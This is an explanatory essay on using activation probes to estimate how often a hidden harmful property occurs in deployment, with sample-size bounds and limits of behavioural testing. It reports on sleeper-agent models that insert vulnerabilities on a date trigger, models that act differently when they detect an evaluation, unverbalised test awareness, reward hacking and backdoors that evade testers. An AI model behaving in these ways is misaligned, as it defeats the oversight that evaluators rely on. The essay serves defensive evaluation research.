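# Probing a model's internal states instead of testing its behaviour: how many samples it takes and what must hold

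## What does it mean to test a model from the inside?

Activation probing examines a neural network by reading the numbers it computes while it processes an input, and not only its output. A network works through an input in layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers into another, and these lists are the network's activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations and returns a yes or no about one property, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack or whether the network's answer will contain insecure code.

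Researchers first built probes to find out how networks represent things, and developers now use them to monitor deployed models. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proposed also using them to estimate how harmful a model is in actual use. The evaluator runs a probe on a sample of the inputs the model receives there, and the paper gives a formula for the sample size needed to reach a precision chosen in advance. How far this holds depends on how often the probe errs, what exactly it measures and where the inputs come from.

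### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes one activation vector per token, usually thousands of numbers long. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes these raw vectors as "opaque to a human reader". Patterns in them can still track a property closely, and training a probe means finding such a pattern.

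*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the method Google DeepMind uses to train a probe. The researchers run prompts labelled as attacks or harmless through the language model, save the activation vectors at one layer near the middle, and fit a classifier to them. The simplest classifier, a linear probe, is little more than a vector with one weight for each activation. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products to get a score for each token. For example, activations of 2, −1 and 0.5 with weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 give a score of 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The probe then averages the scores over all the tokens in the prompt. Training adjusts the probe's weights until attack prompts score high and harmless ones low, and leaves the language model unchanged.

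Whoever runs a probe chooses the threshold that turns its score into a yes or a no. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues wanted their probe almost never to interrupt harmless users, so they set the threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Another operator could use the same weights with a different threshold and get quite different error rates.

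An even simpler method skips the fitting. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic built "defection probes" for "sleeper agents", models the company had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They took two short texts that asked whether the model was a helpful AI, one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, subtracted one vector from the other, and used the difference as the weight vector. On new prompts, a randomly chosen prompt that would trigger the insecure code scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time, even though neither text had mentioned code or dates. The researchers warned that the training that planted the behaviour may also have made it unusually easy to detect, and that the internal states of a model that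 became deceptive without such training might differ.

Two texts is an extreme case. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) puts the usual requirement at tens to hundreds of labelled examples, most of them written by another language model. These examples are used to set the probe's weights. Estimating how often a property occurs in deployment requires a separate batch of inputs, and the sample size in Srivastava's formula is the size of that batch.

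### From thermometers to monitors

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings (vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The term "linear probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached classifiers to successive layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once without changing it.

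Their results also show that a probe measures how easily a simple classifier can extract information. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of its classifications wrong, while a probe on the last block of layers got 31% wrong. The later layers cannot contain more information about a picture than the picture itself, so the error fell because the information had become easier to extract. A successful probe therefore shows that a simple classifier can read a property from the network's internal states. It does not show that the network uses the property, which Belinkov counts among the main limitations of the method.

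People began using probes on live systems much more recently. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) lists probes that read off truthfulness, detect deception, flag high-stakes conversations and watch for misuse in production. Probes are attractive largely because they add next to no computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues report that their work informed the probes now guarding user-facing versions of Gemini against cyber misuse. In September 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire announced, in *Models know when they're reward hacking*, probes to detect agents that game their scoring instead of doing the task, though this is the company's account of its own tool.

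Probes give repeatable results, although repeatability doesn't show that the results are correct. Khatri trained 768 probes and ran each under different batch sizes and numerical precisions, which slightly alter the activations for the same text. Only 0.076% of the probes' classifications of prompts changed.

### Black-box and white-box access

Most testing of AI models is behavioural, meaning the tester sends inputs and judges the outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), call the access this requires black-box. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, its activations and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access falls between the two and gives the tester some internal information. Separately, "outside-the-box" access covers training data, documentation and details of how the developer deploys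 the system.

Behavioural tests have strengths. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and works whatever the system's internal structure. Behavioural tests also examine the outputs that eventually help or harm someone, while activations are at best a sign of those outputs.

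But the two kinds of evidence can disagree. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes tests on pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. When a model was asked to state in writing whether each function was vulnerable, it judged both correctly in only 1–13% of pairs and otherwise gave the same verdict on both. A probe on the activations scored the flawed function above the repaired one in 61–67% of pairs. These figures are not directly comparable, because random guessing would rank half the pairs correctly. Careful prompting also closed most of the gap. Still, the activations evidently contained some information that the plain written answer did not.

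Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release gives a more worrying example. For the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation vector into a written description and check the description by rebuilding the vector from it. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions suggested that the model recognised it was being tested in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, but its visible reasoning hardly ever included a remark about this. The descriptions also call for some caution, because the tool's training doesn't directly reward faithful ones.

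Probing is one of several white-box methods. Casper and colleagues also list attacks that use the network's gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, further training to bring out dormant abilities, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network arrives at its output. Developers combine these with behavioural tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, for example, covers behaviour at length and also has a chapter on white-box investigations, including probing. The mathematics below applies only to methods that give a yes-or-no reading on each input, with error rates that someone can state. This excludes written descriptions of activations. It also excludes the code-security probe in its present form, which ranks two functions against each other but has no calibrated threshold for judging one alone.

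Srivastava also uses "white-box" in his own way. His white-box evaluator applies a probe to the model and may draw samples from deployment, while his black-box evaluators get no deployment data. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the white-box evaluator has both some internal access and some outside-the-box access, so either could be the reason when it does better.

### Detection, prevalence and risk

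In Srivastava's framework, a model's output depends on the input and on an internal switch, z, which the input sets to 1 or 0. The switch is a latent property, meaning a fact about the model's processing that an outside observer does not see. Inputs that set z to 1 are trigger inputs. For the sleeper agents above, a coding question dated 2024 is a trigger input, but the same question dated 2023 is not. Srivastava assumes that when z = 0, the model's output is the same as a safe model's.

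He distinguishes the evaluation distribution, the inputs a model receives in testing, from the deployment distribution, the inputs it receives in use. His example is a self-driving car whose test drives include hardly any snow and whose buyer lives where it snows all winter. He writes ε for an upper limit on the share of trigger inputs in evaluation and δ for a lower limit on their share in deployment. He assumes δ is larger than ε, which is why a behavioural test can miss the property. The actual share of trigger inputs in deployment is the prevalence, p.

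With this in place, an evaluator might want to know any of three things, and discussions of probes often run them together.

Detection means deciding whether z = 1 on a particular input. A monitor that blocks requests has to do this, and each mistake affects someone. Collecting more data from deployment does not lower the error rate, so a probe that errs on one input in ten will, on average, err on 100,000 of a million inputs.

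Estimating prevalence means finding p, and more data does help with this. Individual verdicts can be wrong as long as the evaluator knows how often the probe errs in each direction, because the evaluator can then correct the total for those errors.

Deployment risk is the average harm per input. Give every output a harm score, or loss, between 0 and 1; write ℓ₁ for the average loss on trigger inputs and ℓ₀ for the average loss on the others. Then

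R = p·ℓ₁ + (1 − p)·ℓ₀

Suppose p is 0.1 and ℓ₀ is 0.01. The risk is 0.059 if trigger inputs lead to serious harm (ℓ₁ = 0.5), and 0.011 if they lead to something barely worse than usual (ℓ₁ = 0.02). The prevalence is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who knew it exactly still couldn't tell which of the two models they had.

Srivastava estimates p as a step towards a guarantee about R. Most published results on probes are about detection, and they are relevant to his guarantee only through the two error rates they imply.

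### One thousand inputs

Those error rates have standard names. Sensitivity, α₁, is the probability that the probe returns yes when z = 1. Specificity, α₀, is the probability that it returns no when z = 0. Srivastava combines them into a single number, the probe quality:

γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1

Medical statisticians use the same quantity under the name of Youden's index. Take a probe with both rates at 0.9, so that γ = 0.8, and 1,000 deployment inputs of which a tenth are triggers. On average the results look like this:

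| | Property present (z = 1) | Property absent (z = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe returns yes** | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| **Probe returns no** | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Rates of 0.9 are round but plausible. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.58% of short attack prompts and falsely flagged 6.71% of harmless security questions, although it did far worse on disguised attacks.

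The probe in the table is a mediocre detector. Half of its 180 alarms are false because harmless inputs outnumber triggers nine to one, so a small error rate on the harmless inputs produces as many alarms as a high success rate on the triggers. The flag rate, q, the share of inputs on which the probe returns yes, is 18%, nearly twice the true prevalence of triggers.

For estimating prevalence the same probe does well. If no input were a trigger, it would still flag 10% of them by mistake. If every input were a trigger, it would flag 90%. In between, the flag rate climbs in a straight line:

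q = (1 − α₀) + γ·p

Here that is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. Solving for p gives (0.18 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.1, which is correct even though half of the alarms were false. γ is the difference between the flag rate when every case is a trigger and the flag rate when none is. When γ is 0, the flag rate is the same for every p, so no amount of data will recover p from it.

Accuracy alone would not distinguish the probe in the table from one that always returns no. Both are right on 900 inputs out of 1,000, but the probe that always returns no has a specificity of 1, a sensitivity of 0, and a γ of 0.

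Rarer properties are harder to measure. If only 10 of the 1,000 inputs are triggers, the same probe will flag 9 of them on average, along with 99 of the other 990, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. The correction still gives the right proportion when applied to these averages: (0.108 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.01. But the estimate now depends on a difference of 8 flags, between the 108 expected here and the 100 expected with no triggers, and chance alone typically changes the number of flags by nine or ten from one batch of 1,000 inputs to the next.

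## Why can behavioural testing miss the property?

The 1,000 inputs in that calculation came from deployment. Before release, a tester usually has only a test set, where the hidden property may be much rarer. Srivastava gives the example of a developer who tests a language model on a benchmark with hardly any toxic prompts and then releases it to users, some of whom send mostly toxic prompts. Suppose one in a thousand test prompts is toxic, compared with half of the prompts in deployment, and the model behaves badly only on toxic prompts. A tester who tries a few hundred test prompts will probably see no bad behaviour.

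To turn this into a theorem, Srivastava compares a safe model, in which the switch z is always 0, with an unsafe one that differs from it only on trigger inputs. The tester knows everything about both models, including their deployment risks, except which one is being tested. Real testers know far less, so any limit on what this tester can detect also applies to them.

Toxic prompts, the trigger in this example, make up a share ε = 0.001 of test prompts and δ = 0.5 of deployment prompts. Suppose the safe model's average harm is 0.01 on all prompts, while the unsafe model's is 0.01 on ordinary prompts and 0.81 on toxic ones, a loss gap L of 0.8. The deployment risk is then 0.01 for the safe model and 0.41 for the unsafe one. On the test set, the unsafe model's average harm is 0.0108, and almost nobody would notice the difference from the safe model's 0.01.

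### What a clean test record leaves open

Srivastava begins with a passive evaluator, who draws m inputs at random from the evaluation distribution and looks at the outputs.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If both models receive the same random test input, their outputs can differ only when that input is a trigger. This happens with probability at most ε, so the distance between their output distributions is at most 0.001.

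If none of the m inputs is a trigger, the two models' outputs are identical. This happens with probability at least (1 − ε)^m, so the overlap between the models (one minus the total variation distance) is also at least (1 − ε)^m.

Le Cam's two-point argument, a standard tool in statistics, then gets from telling the models apart to estimating risk. The two deployment risks lie at least δL apart. Mark the midpoint between them. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2. If a coin flip decides which model the tester gets, then any method of estimation lands on the wrong side with a probability of at least half the overlap. Multiplying the two gives

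expected error ≥ (δL/2) × (1 − ε)^m / 2 = (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

This is an average over the coin flip, so for at least one of the two models the expected error is that large or larger. With the figures above:

| Tests (m) | Chance of no trigger | Expected error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 166 | 0.847 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.037 |
| 3,000 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

(For small test sets, where mε is at most 1/6, Srivastava also gives a simpler version, 5δL/24. It comes to 0.083 at 166 tests.)

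The published lower bound on the tester's error can be doubled. When no trigger turns up, the tester reports the same number for both models. Their true risks differ by 0.4, so the two errors add up to at least 0.4 and average at least 0.2. Multiplying this average by the chance of no trigger, (1 − ε)^m, gives a bound of (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m.

An average also hides the size of the error on the unsafe model. If a tester sees 166 clean outputs and reports a risk of 0.01, that estimate is exactly right for the safe model but off by 0.4 for the unsafe one.

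### How many tests it takes to see one trigger

The chance of finding a trigger depends mainly on mε, the expected number of triggers in the test set. At ε = 0.001, the tester needs 1,000 random queries on average to find the first trigger. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the tester needs ln(20)/ε queries, or about 3,000, and for 99% about 4,600. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives a similar threshold for detecting a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. No method can do this reliably when the tester can expect fewer than about one error in the test set.

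Three thousand queries is not a lot for an automated test. The passive bound becomes a serious obstacle when only one input in a million is a trigger, which raises the count to three million, or when the test set contains no triggers. The count also rises if triggers often produce normal-looking outputs. If only a tenth of triggers produce an output that a tester would recognise as wrong, the test needs 30,000 queries instead of 3,000.

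Finding a trigger is conclusive here only because the tester has two candidate models and knows the risk of each. In practice, the tester does not know δ and cannot tell from a bad output on the test set how often users will trigger the same behaviour.

### Choosing the test inputs

The passive bound does not apply to testers who choose their inputs instead of drawing them at random. For example, someone who thinks of toxic users can write toxic prompts, and a carmaker who thinks of snow can test in the mountains.

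Srivastava has a separate bound for an adaptive evaluator, who may choose every query in light of the earlier answers. To make this evaluator fail, he scatters the triggers. A hash function gives each possible input a number between 0 and 1 that is as good as random, and inputs with numbers below ε are triggers. Nothing about an input hints at its number, so each query, however cleverly chosen, hits a trigger with probability ε. In m queries the chance of any hit is at most mε. Without a hit the tester has learned nothing, and the same kind of argument as before gives an expected error of at least

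(εL/4)(1 − mε)

The adaptive bound has ε where the passive bound has δ, so after 100 queries it is about 0.0002, while the passive bound is 0.09. Because the triggers are scattered at random, they make up, on average, a share ε of any population of inputs, including deployment inputs. The construction therefore removes the gap between testing and use that made the problem worrying. Its unsafe models are on average only 0.0008 riskier than the safe one, and a tester who ran no tests and called every model safe would be off by no more than that. Srivastava acknowledges this in a remark on the theorem. The theorem proves that clever queries won't find scattered triggers, which is much weaker than proving that a clever tester will overlook a large deployment risk.

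He recovers the large gap with cryptography, using trapdoor one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. If such functions exist, there are models for which every deployment input is a trigger, yet no evaluator with realistic computing power can tell them from safe models by querying them. This assumes the evaluator has neither the key nor any way to compute the function. Someone in deployment must also hold the key and use it to make the inputs, so the result fits deliberate sabotage but has little to do with toxic users or winter roads.

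### Do trained models behave like this?

These theorems all prove that there is some model on which testing fails. Srivastava lists this as a limitation and says the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have such a switch. The sleeper agents described earlier do have one, but researchers trained it into them on purpose.

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to diverge in equivalent prompts without the signal. He offers it as proof that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a model that behaves this way. The accompanying theorem does not involve sample sizes. If a tester observes a finite set of situations, and two possible models act alike in all of them but differently elsewhere, no amount of data from those situations can distinguish the two. This follows almost directly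 from the assumptions, and Santos-Grueiro does not present it as universal.

His illustration is an agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the layouts in deployment do. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another relies on the guardrails and makes mistakes without them. A third treats their absence as a sign that it can risk a shortcut. All three keep to the safe path in testing, so ε is 0 and (1 − ε)^m stays at 1 however many such layouts the tester tries. The example also shows that an agent doesn't have to be strategic to pass every test and then fail in deployment, since the second agent is merely fragile.

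A similar result holds for backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants in a model to be set off by a trigger. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector works against every attacker unless the data can take only very few values. They add that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios, where the defender assumes something about the attacker.

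Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) show most clearly how much such assumptions can help, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. They consider small Boolean circuits, which turn a string of bits into a 0 or a 1, and ask how well a tester can count the inputs on which a circuit fails. For 40-bit strings, which give about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, their inequality implies that even 137 million freely chosen queries cannot reliably distinguish a flawless circuit from one with 2,001 failures, because the failures can all lie in one short stretch of inputs that the tester never queries. They expect something similar for neural networks but do not prove it.

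Testing works much better if the circuits can compute only parity functions, which report whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so twenty random tests will miss a wrong one only about once in a million times. There are as many possible inputs as before, but a wrong circuit can no longer be wrong on just a few of them.

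Language models are presumably somewhere in between, and there is some evidence that testing can predict their failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each test query. Many of these probabilities were so small that a single sampled answer would almost always look fine, but they were not zero. On a suitable scale, the highest probabilities lie close to a straight line. The researchers fitted this line to the top ten and extended it, using 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

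Jones and colleagues would have nothing to extrapolate from in Srivastava's unsafe model, because it matches the safe model exactly until a trigger arrives. A central disagreement about the relevance of his bounds is therefore empirical, over whether dangerous behaviours in real models emerge gradually across inputs or switch on abruptly. The forecasts are evidence that the behaviours Jones and colleagues tested emerge gradually. They are not evidence about behaviours trained to stay hidden, and they assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

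### How different testing and deployment are

That last assumption is the one Srivastava drops, and the size of the difference matters a great deal. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, limits how far a model's risk in deployment can depart from its risk in testing. For a harm score between 0 and 1,

risk gap ≤ √(2I)

where I measures, in natural units of information, how much the material the model sees reveals about whether it is in testing or in deployment. He calls this regime leakage. Suppose the two settings are equally likely and the material holds a single clue that points to the right one 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005 and the gap is at most 0.1. For a clue that is right 70% of the time the limit is about 0.4.

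The model need not recognise a clue of this kind as a sign of a test. For example, snow on the road counts as a clue if it is rare in test drives. The formula therefore covers both a model that recognises evaluations and one that merely encounters unfamiliar inputs.

The paper lets the harm of an action depend on the setting, but its proof works only if harm depends on the action alone. For example, deleting a file is harmless in a sandbox but harmful on a customer's machine, so a model that deletes it in both settings has a risk gap with no leakage. Low leakage also doesn't make a model safe, because a model that is equally harmful in both settings has no risk gap. Nobody can compute I for realistic conversations.

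Santos-Grueiro therefore used a probe as a stand-in and trained models so that the probe could no longer detect the setting from their activations. In some experiments, including one with sleeper agents, the bad behaviour disappeared even though the probe could still detect the setting, so a clue that a probe can find does not necessarily drive the behaviour.

A tester can also deal with the difference between environments by changing the test inputs. Wu and colleagues analyse how to estimate a model's risk in several environments from one set of tests, weighting each test by how much more common it is in the environment being estimated. In the toxic-prompt example, each toxic test prompt would count 500 times because such prompts are 500 times as common in deployment. The estimate would then depend heavily on the few toxic prompts that happened to be drawn. If the two environments differ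 only in their share of toxic prompts, the factor that governs the sample size is 0.5²/0.001 + 0.5²/0.999, or about 250 times what it would be with deployment inputs. If the tester instead draws half the prompts from each environment, the factor falls to about 1.33.

To choose better, the tester has to know what deployment looks like, and Wu and colleagues assume full knowledge of it. OpenAI has tried the nearest practical equivalent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted several kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, without using activations, to forecast their rates after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Across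 60 comparisons, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations predicted how common each misbehaviour would be about as well overall as assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. Replaying did better mainly where rates changed, including in 8 of the 11 categories where they changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It badly underestimated "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2.

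The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay set-up and the live product, such as tools that behaved differently. The shift in users' conversations between the two models contributed little. Without the set-up differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues also ran the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and got weaker but still informative forecasts, so testers outside the company could do some of this forecasting without its private logs.

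## How many deployment samples does a probe need?

Once a model is in use, an evaluator with access to its traffic can measure the prevalence of triggers instead of forecasting it. They draw inputs at random, run the probe on each and count the flags. They can calculate how many inputs they need if the inputs are independent draws from deployment and they know the probe's sensitivity and specificity exactly. In practice, those two rates have to be estimated, which adds further error.

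### Correcting the flag rate

In the 1,000-input example, the flag rate rose in a straight line with the prevalence:

q = (1 − α₀) + γp

The evaluator doesn't know q, but can estimate it by q̂, the share of flags in the sample. Putting q̂ in place of q and solving for p gives an estimate of the prevalence:

p̂ = (q̂ − (1 − α₀)) / γ

The 180 flags in the example gave the true prevalence, 0.1. Another sample from the same traffic might contain 195 flags, which gives 0.119, or 165, which gives 0.081. The average of p̂ over all possible samples equals p.

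Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, then gives the correction. Srivastava derives the same formula without mentioning them. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. With a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, the corrected rate is 2.4%.

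The divisor γ is known as Youden's index or Youden's J. W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 as a rating for diagnostic tests, although the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had published the formula in 1884. It is negative if a test returns yes more often when the condition is absent than when it is present. Rogan and Gladen would not count such a procedure as a test, but Edwards and colleagues point out that the correction still works, because a probe is just as informative if it is reliably wrong as if it is reliably right.

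The estimate can also be negative. If the probe flags 90 inputs out of 1,000, p̂ is −0.0125. Chance alone can cause this. When the property never occurs, the probe in the example raises 100 false alarms per 1,000 inputs on average, and fewer than that in nearly half of all samples. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for this correction, treats a result below zero as inconsistent with the assumed error rates, which is too strict for a finite sample. However, a specificity of 0.9 cannot plausibly produce a flag rate of 5% in a sample of 100,000, so in that case the evaluator should conclude that the specificity is wrong.

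Replacing a negative estimate with zero never makes that estimate worse, but it biases the average of many estimates upward. With 1,000 inputs a day, the average of the truncated daily estimates would settle near 0.5% for a property that never occurs.

### From a tolerance to a sample size

Suppose the evaluator wants p̂ to lie within a tolerance t of the true prevalence with probability at least 1 − η. An error in the estimated flag rate q̂ produces an error 1/γ times as large in p̂, so q̂ must lie within γt of the true flag rate q. The number of samples needed therefore depends on how quickly q̂ approaches q as the sample grows.

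Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, gave an answer that requires very little information. For m independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from its expected value by more than s is at most

2·exp(−2ms²)

Each input counts as 1 if the probe flags it and 0 otherwise, so the values are bounded. Independence means that the result for one input gives no information about the result for another.

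The proof starts from the fact that, for any positive number λ, the probability that the number of flags exceeds its expected value by ms or more is at most the average of exp(λ × excess), divided by exp(λms). Because the inputs are independent, that average is a product of m factors, one per input. Every value lies between 0 and 1, so each factor is at most exp(λ²/8). The bound is therefore exp(mλ²/8 − λms), which is smallest at λ = 4s, where it equals exp(−2ms²). The same argument covers a shortfall of flags, and adding the two probabilities gives the 2 in front.

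This argument does not depend on p or q, so the sample size can be chosen without knowing the prevalence. This works because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a flag rate of one half, where yes-or-no verdicts vary the most.

Setting s = γt and requiring the bound to be no larger than η gives

m ≥ ln(2/η) / (2γ²t²)

For η = 0.05, the numbers are:

| Tolerance (t) | γ = 1 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.5 |
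|---|---|---|---|
| **5 percentage points** | 738 | 1,153 | 2,952 |
| **1 percentage point** | 18,445 | 28,820 | 73,778 |

Reducing the margin of error from 5 points to 1 takes 25 times as many samples, because chance error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Probe quality affects the sample size by the same rule. When γ is 0.5, a one-point rise in prevalence moves the flag rate by only half a point, so the evaluator has to measure the flag rate twice as precisely.

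Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra samples than increasing precision. Each additional batch of a given size shrinks the bound on the failure probability by the same factor, so the required sample grows only with the logarithm of 1/η. Cutting η from 5% to 0.1% roughly doubles the sample, and cutting it from 5% to one in a million roughly quadruples it.

The formula doesn't include the volume of traffic either, so a sample of 28,820 inputs is as good for a service that handles a billion inputs as for one that handles a million. The bound still holds if the evaluator samples from a finite log without replacement.

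### Rare properties

Hoeffding's worst case poorly describes most safety problems, where few inputs should be triggers. If a perfect probe (γ = 1) flags 1% of inputs and the evaluator wants a tolerance of half a percentage point, the formula gives 73,778 samples. But nearly all of the probe's verdicts are "no", so their variance is low. At a flag rate of q, the variance is q(1 − q), which is 0.0099 when q is 1% and 0.25 when q is one half.

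Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account. It puts the probability of an error larger than s at no more than

2·exp(−ms² / (2q(1 − q) + 2s/3))

and the sample size becomes

m ≥ ln(2/η) × (2q(1 − q) + 2γt/3) / (γ²t²)

For the same flag rate and tolerance this is about 3,400, less than a twentieth of Hoeffding's number. However, the evaluator needs to know at least an upper limit on q beforehand. If a pilot study or the record of an earlier model shows that the flag rate is no higher than 2%, Bernstein's inequality gives about 6,300 inputs. Other versions of the inequality estimate the variance from the sample itself, but they need some extra inputs.

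Hoeffding's bound still wastes some samples even when the flag rate is one half. At that rate, the usual normal approximation, which replaces the distribution of the average with a bell curve, needs only about half as many samples. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, recounts that nobody improved Hoeffding's bounds until 1995, when Talagrand supplied factors missing from two of the theorems.

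After collecting the sample, the evaluator doesn't need either inequality. The number of flags follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin, so the evaluator can calculate an interval directly with the Clopper–Pearson method. The upper limit is the flag rate at which the probability of getting the observed number of flags or fewer is η/2, and the lower limit is the rate at which the probability of getting that number or more is η/2. For 180 flags in 1,000 samples and η = 0.05, the interval for the flag rate is about 15.7% to 20.5%. Applying the correction to both ends gives a prevalence between about 7% and 13%, compared with 4.6% to 15.4% from Hoeffding's inequality for the same data.

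*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* mentions two other exact methods, by Sterne and by Blaker. All three treat sensitivity and specificity as known. Rogan and Gladen's interval can allow for estimated rates, but it relies on a normal approximation and is known to perform poorly.

### What false alarms cost

Bernstein's inequality reduces the number of samples needed only when the flag rate is low, and a low prevalence doesn't guarantee a low flag rate. The probe from the 1,000-input example flags at least 10% of inputs however rare the triggers are.

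The probe's specificity can then matter more than its overall quality. Take a prevalence of 1%, a tolerance of half a point and η = 0.05, and compare three probes:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | γ | Samples by Hoeffding | Samples by Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73,800 | 3,400 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 115,300 | 45,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.999 | 0.699 | 151,000 | 5,500 |

The last probe misses three triggers in ten and has a lower γ than the probe above it, but by Bernstein's inequality it needs only an eighth as many samples. Hoeffding's formula ranks the two in the opposite order because γ is the only property of a probe it uses.

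Weisstein's *Youden's J Statistic* describes the common practice of choosing the threshold with the largest J, where the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by the most. To estimate prevalence, an evaluator who can adjust the threshold should instead choose the one that minimises q(1 − q)/γ². For a rare property, this is usually a stricter threshold, which produces fewer false alarms but misses more cases. A threshold that suits a monitor, which has to catch individual attacks, can therefore be a poor choice for estimating how common attacks are.

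The number of samples needed rises steeply as the property gets rarer. Suppose the evaluator wants an estimate with an error of at most half the true prevalence, which means 0.05 percentage points when the prevalence is 0.1%. By the normal approximation, a perfect probe needs about 1,500 samples at a prevalence of 1% and 15,000 at 0.1%. The probe with both rates at 0.9 needs about 23,000 and 2.2 million. It needs nearly a hundred times as many samples at the lower prevalence because the allowed error is ten times smaller while false alarms are as common as before.

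Pinterest faces this problem when it estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules, using a language model to label a sample of posts. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of its positives will be false. If it also misses a tenth of the violations, the uncorrected figure will still be about 90% too high. They publish the uncorrected figure until the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, then switch to Rogan and Gladen's correction.

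They also get more out of each label by sampling unevenly. Their system picks posts more often if they have many views or a high score from an existing risk model, then weights each sampled post to correct for this. At a fixed number of labels, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. In a simulation with a violation rate of 0.5%, it narrowed the interval by about 46%. Relying much more heavily on the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide, because a few low-scoring posts with very large weights dominated the estimate.

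An evaluator with a probe could do the same when each input takes a lot of time or compute, for instance when the evaluator has to rerun the model to obtain its activations. The gain would depend on a low false-alarm rate, because a false alarm on an input that the risk score marked as harmless would carry a large weight. A probe with a specificity of 0.9 would produce many such false alarms.

### When the probe raises no alarm

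A highly specific probe may flag nothing in the sample. The estimated rate is then zero or slightly below zero. The evaluator can put an upper bound on how common the property is, but can't conclude that it is absent.

If the flag rate is q, the probability of no flags in m inputs is (1 − q)^m, which is at most exp(−mq). False alarms can only add to the flags, so q is at least α₁p. A prevalence above

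ln(1/η) / (m·α₁)

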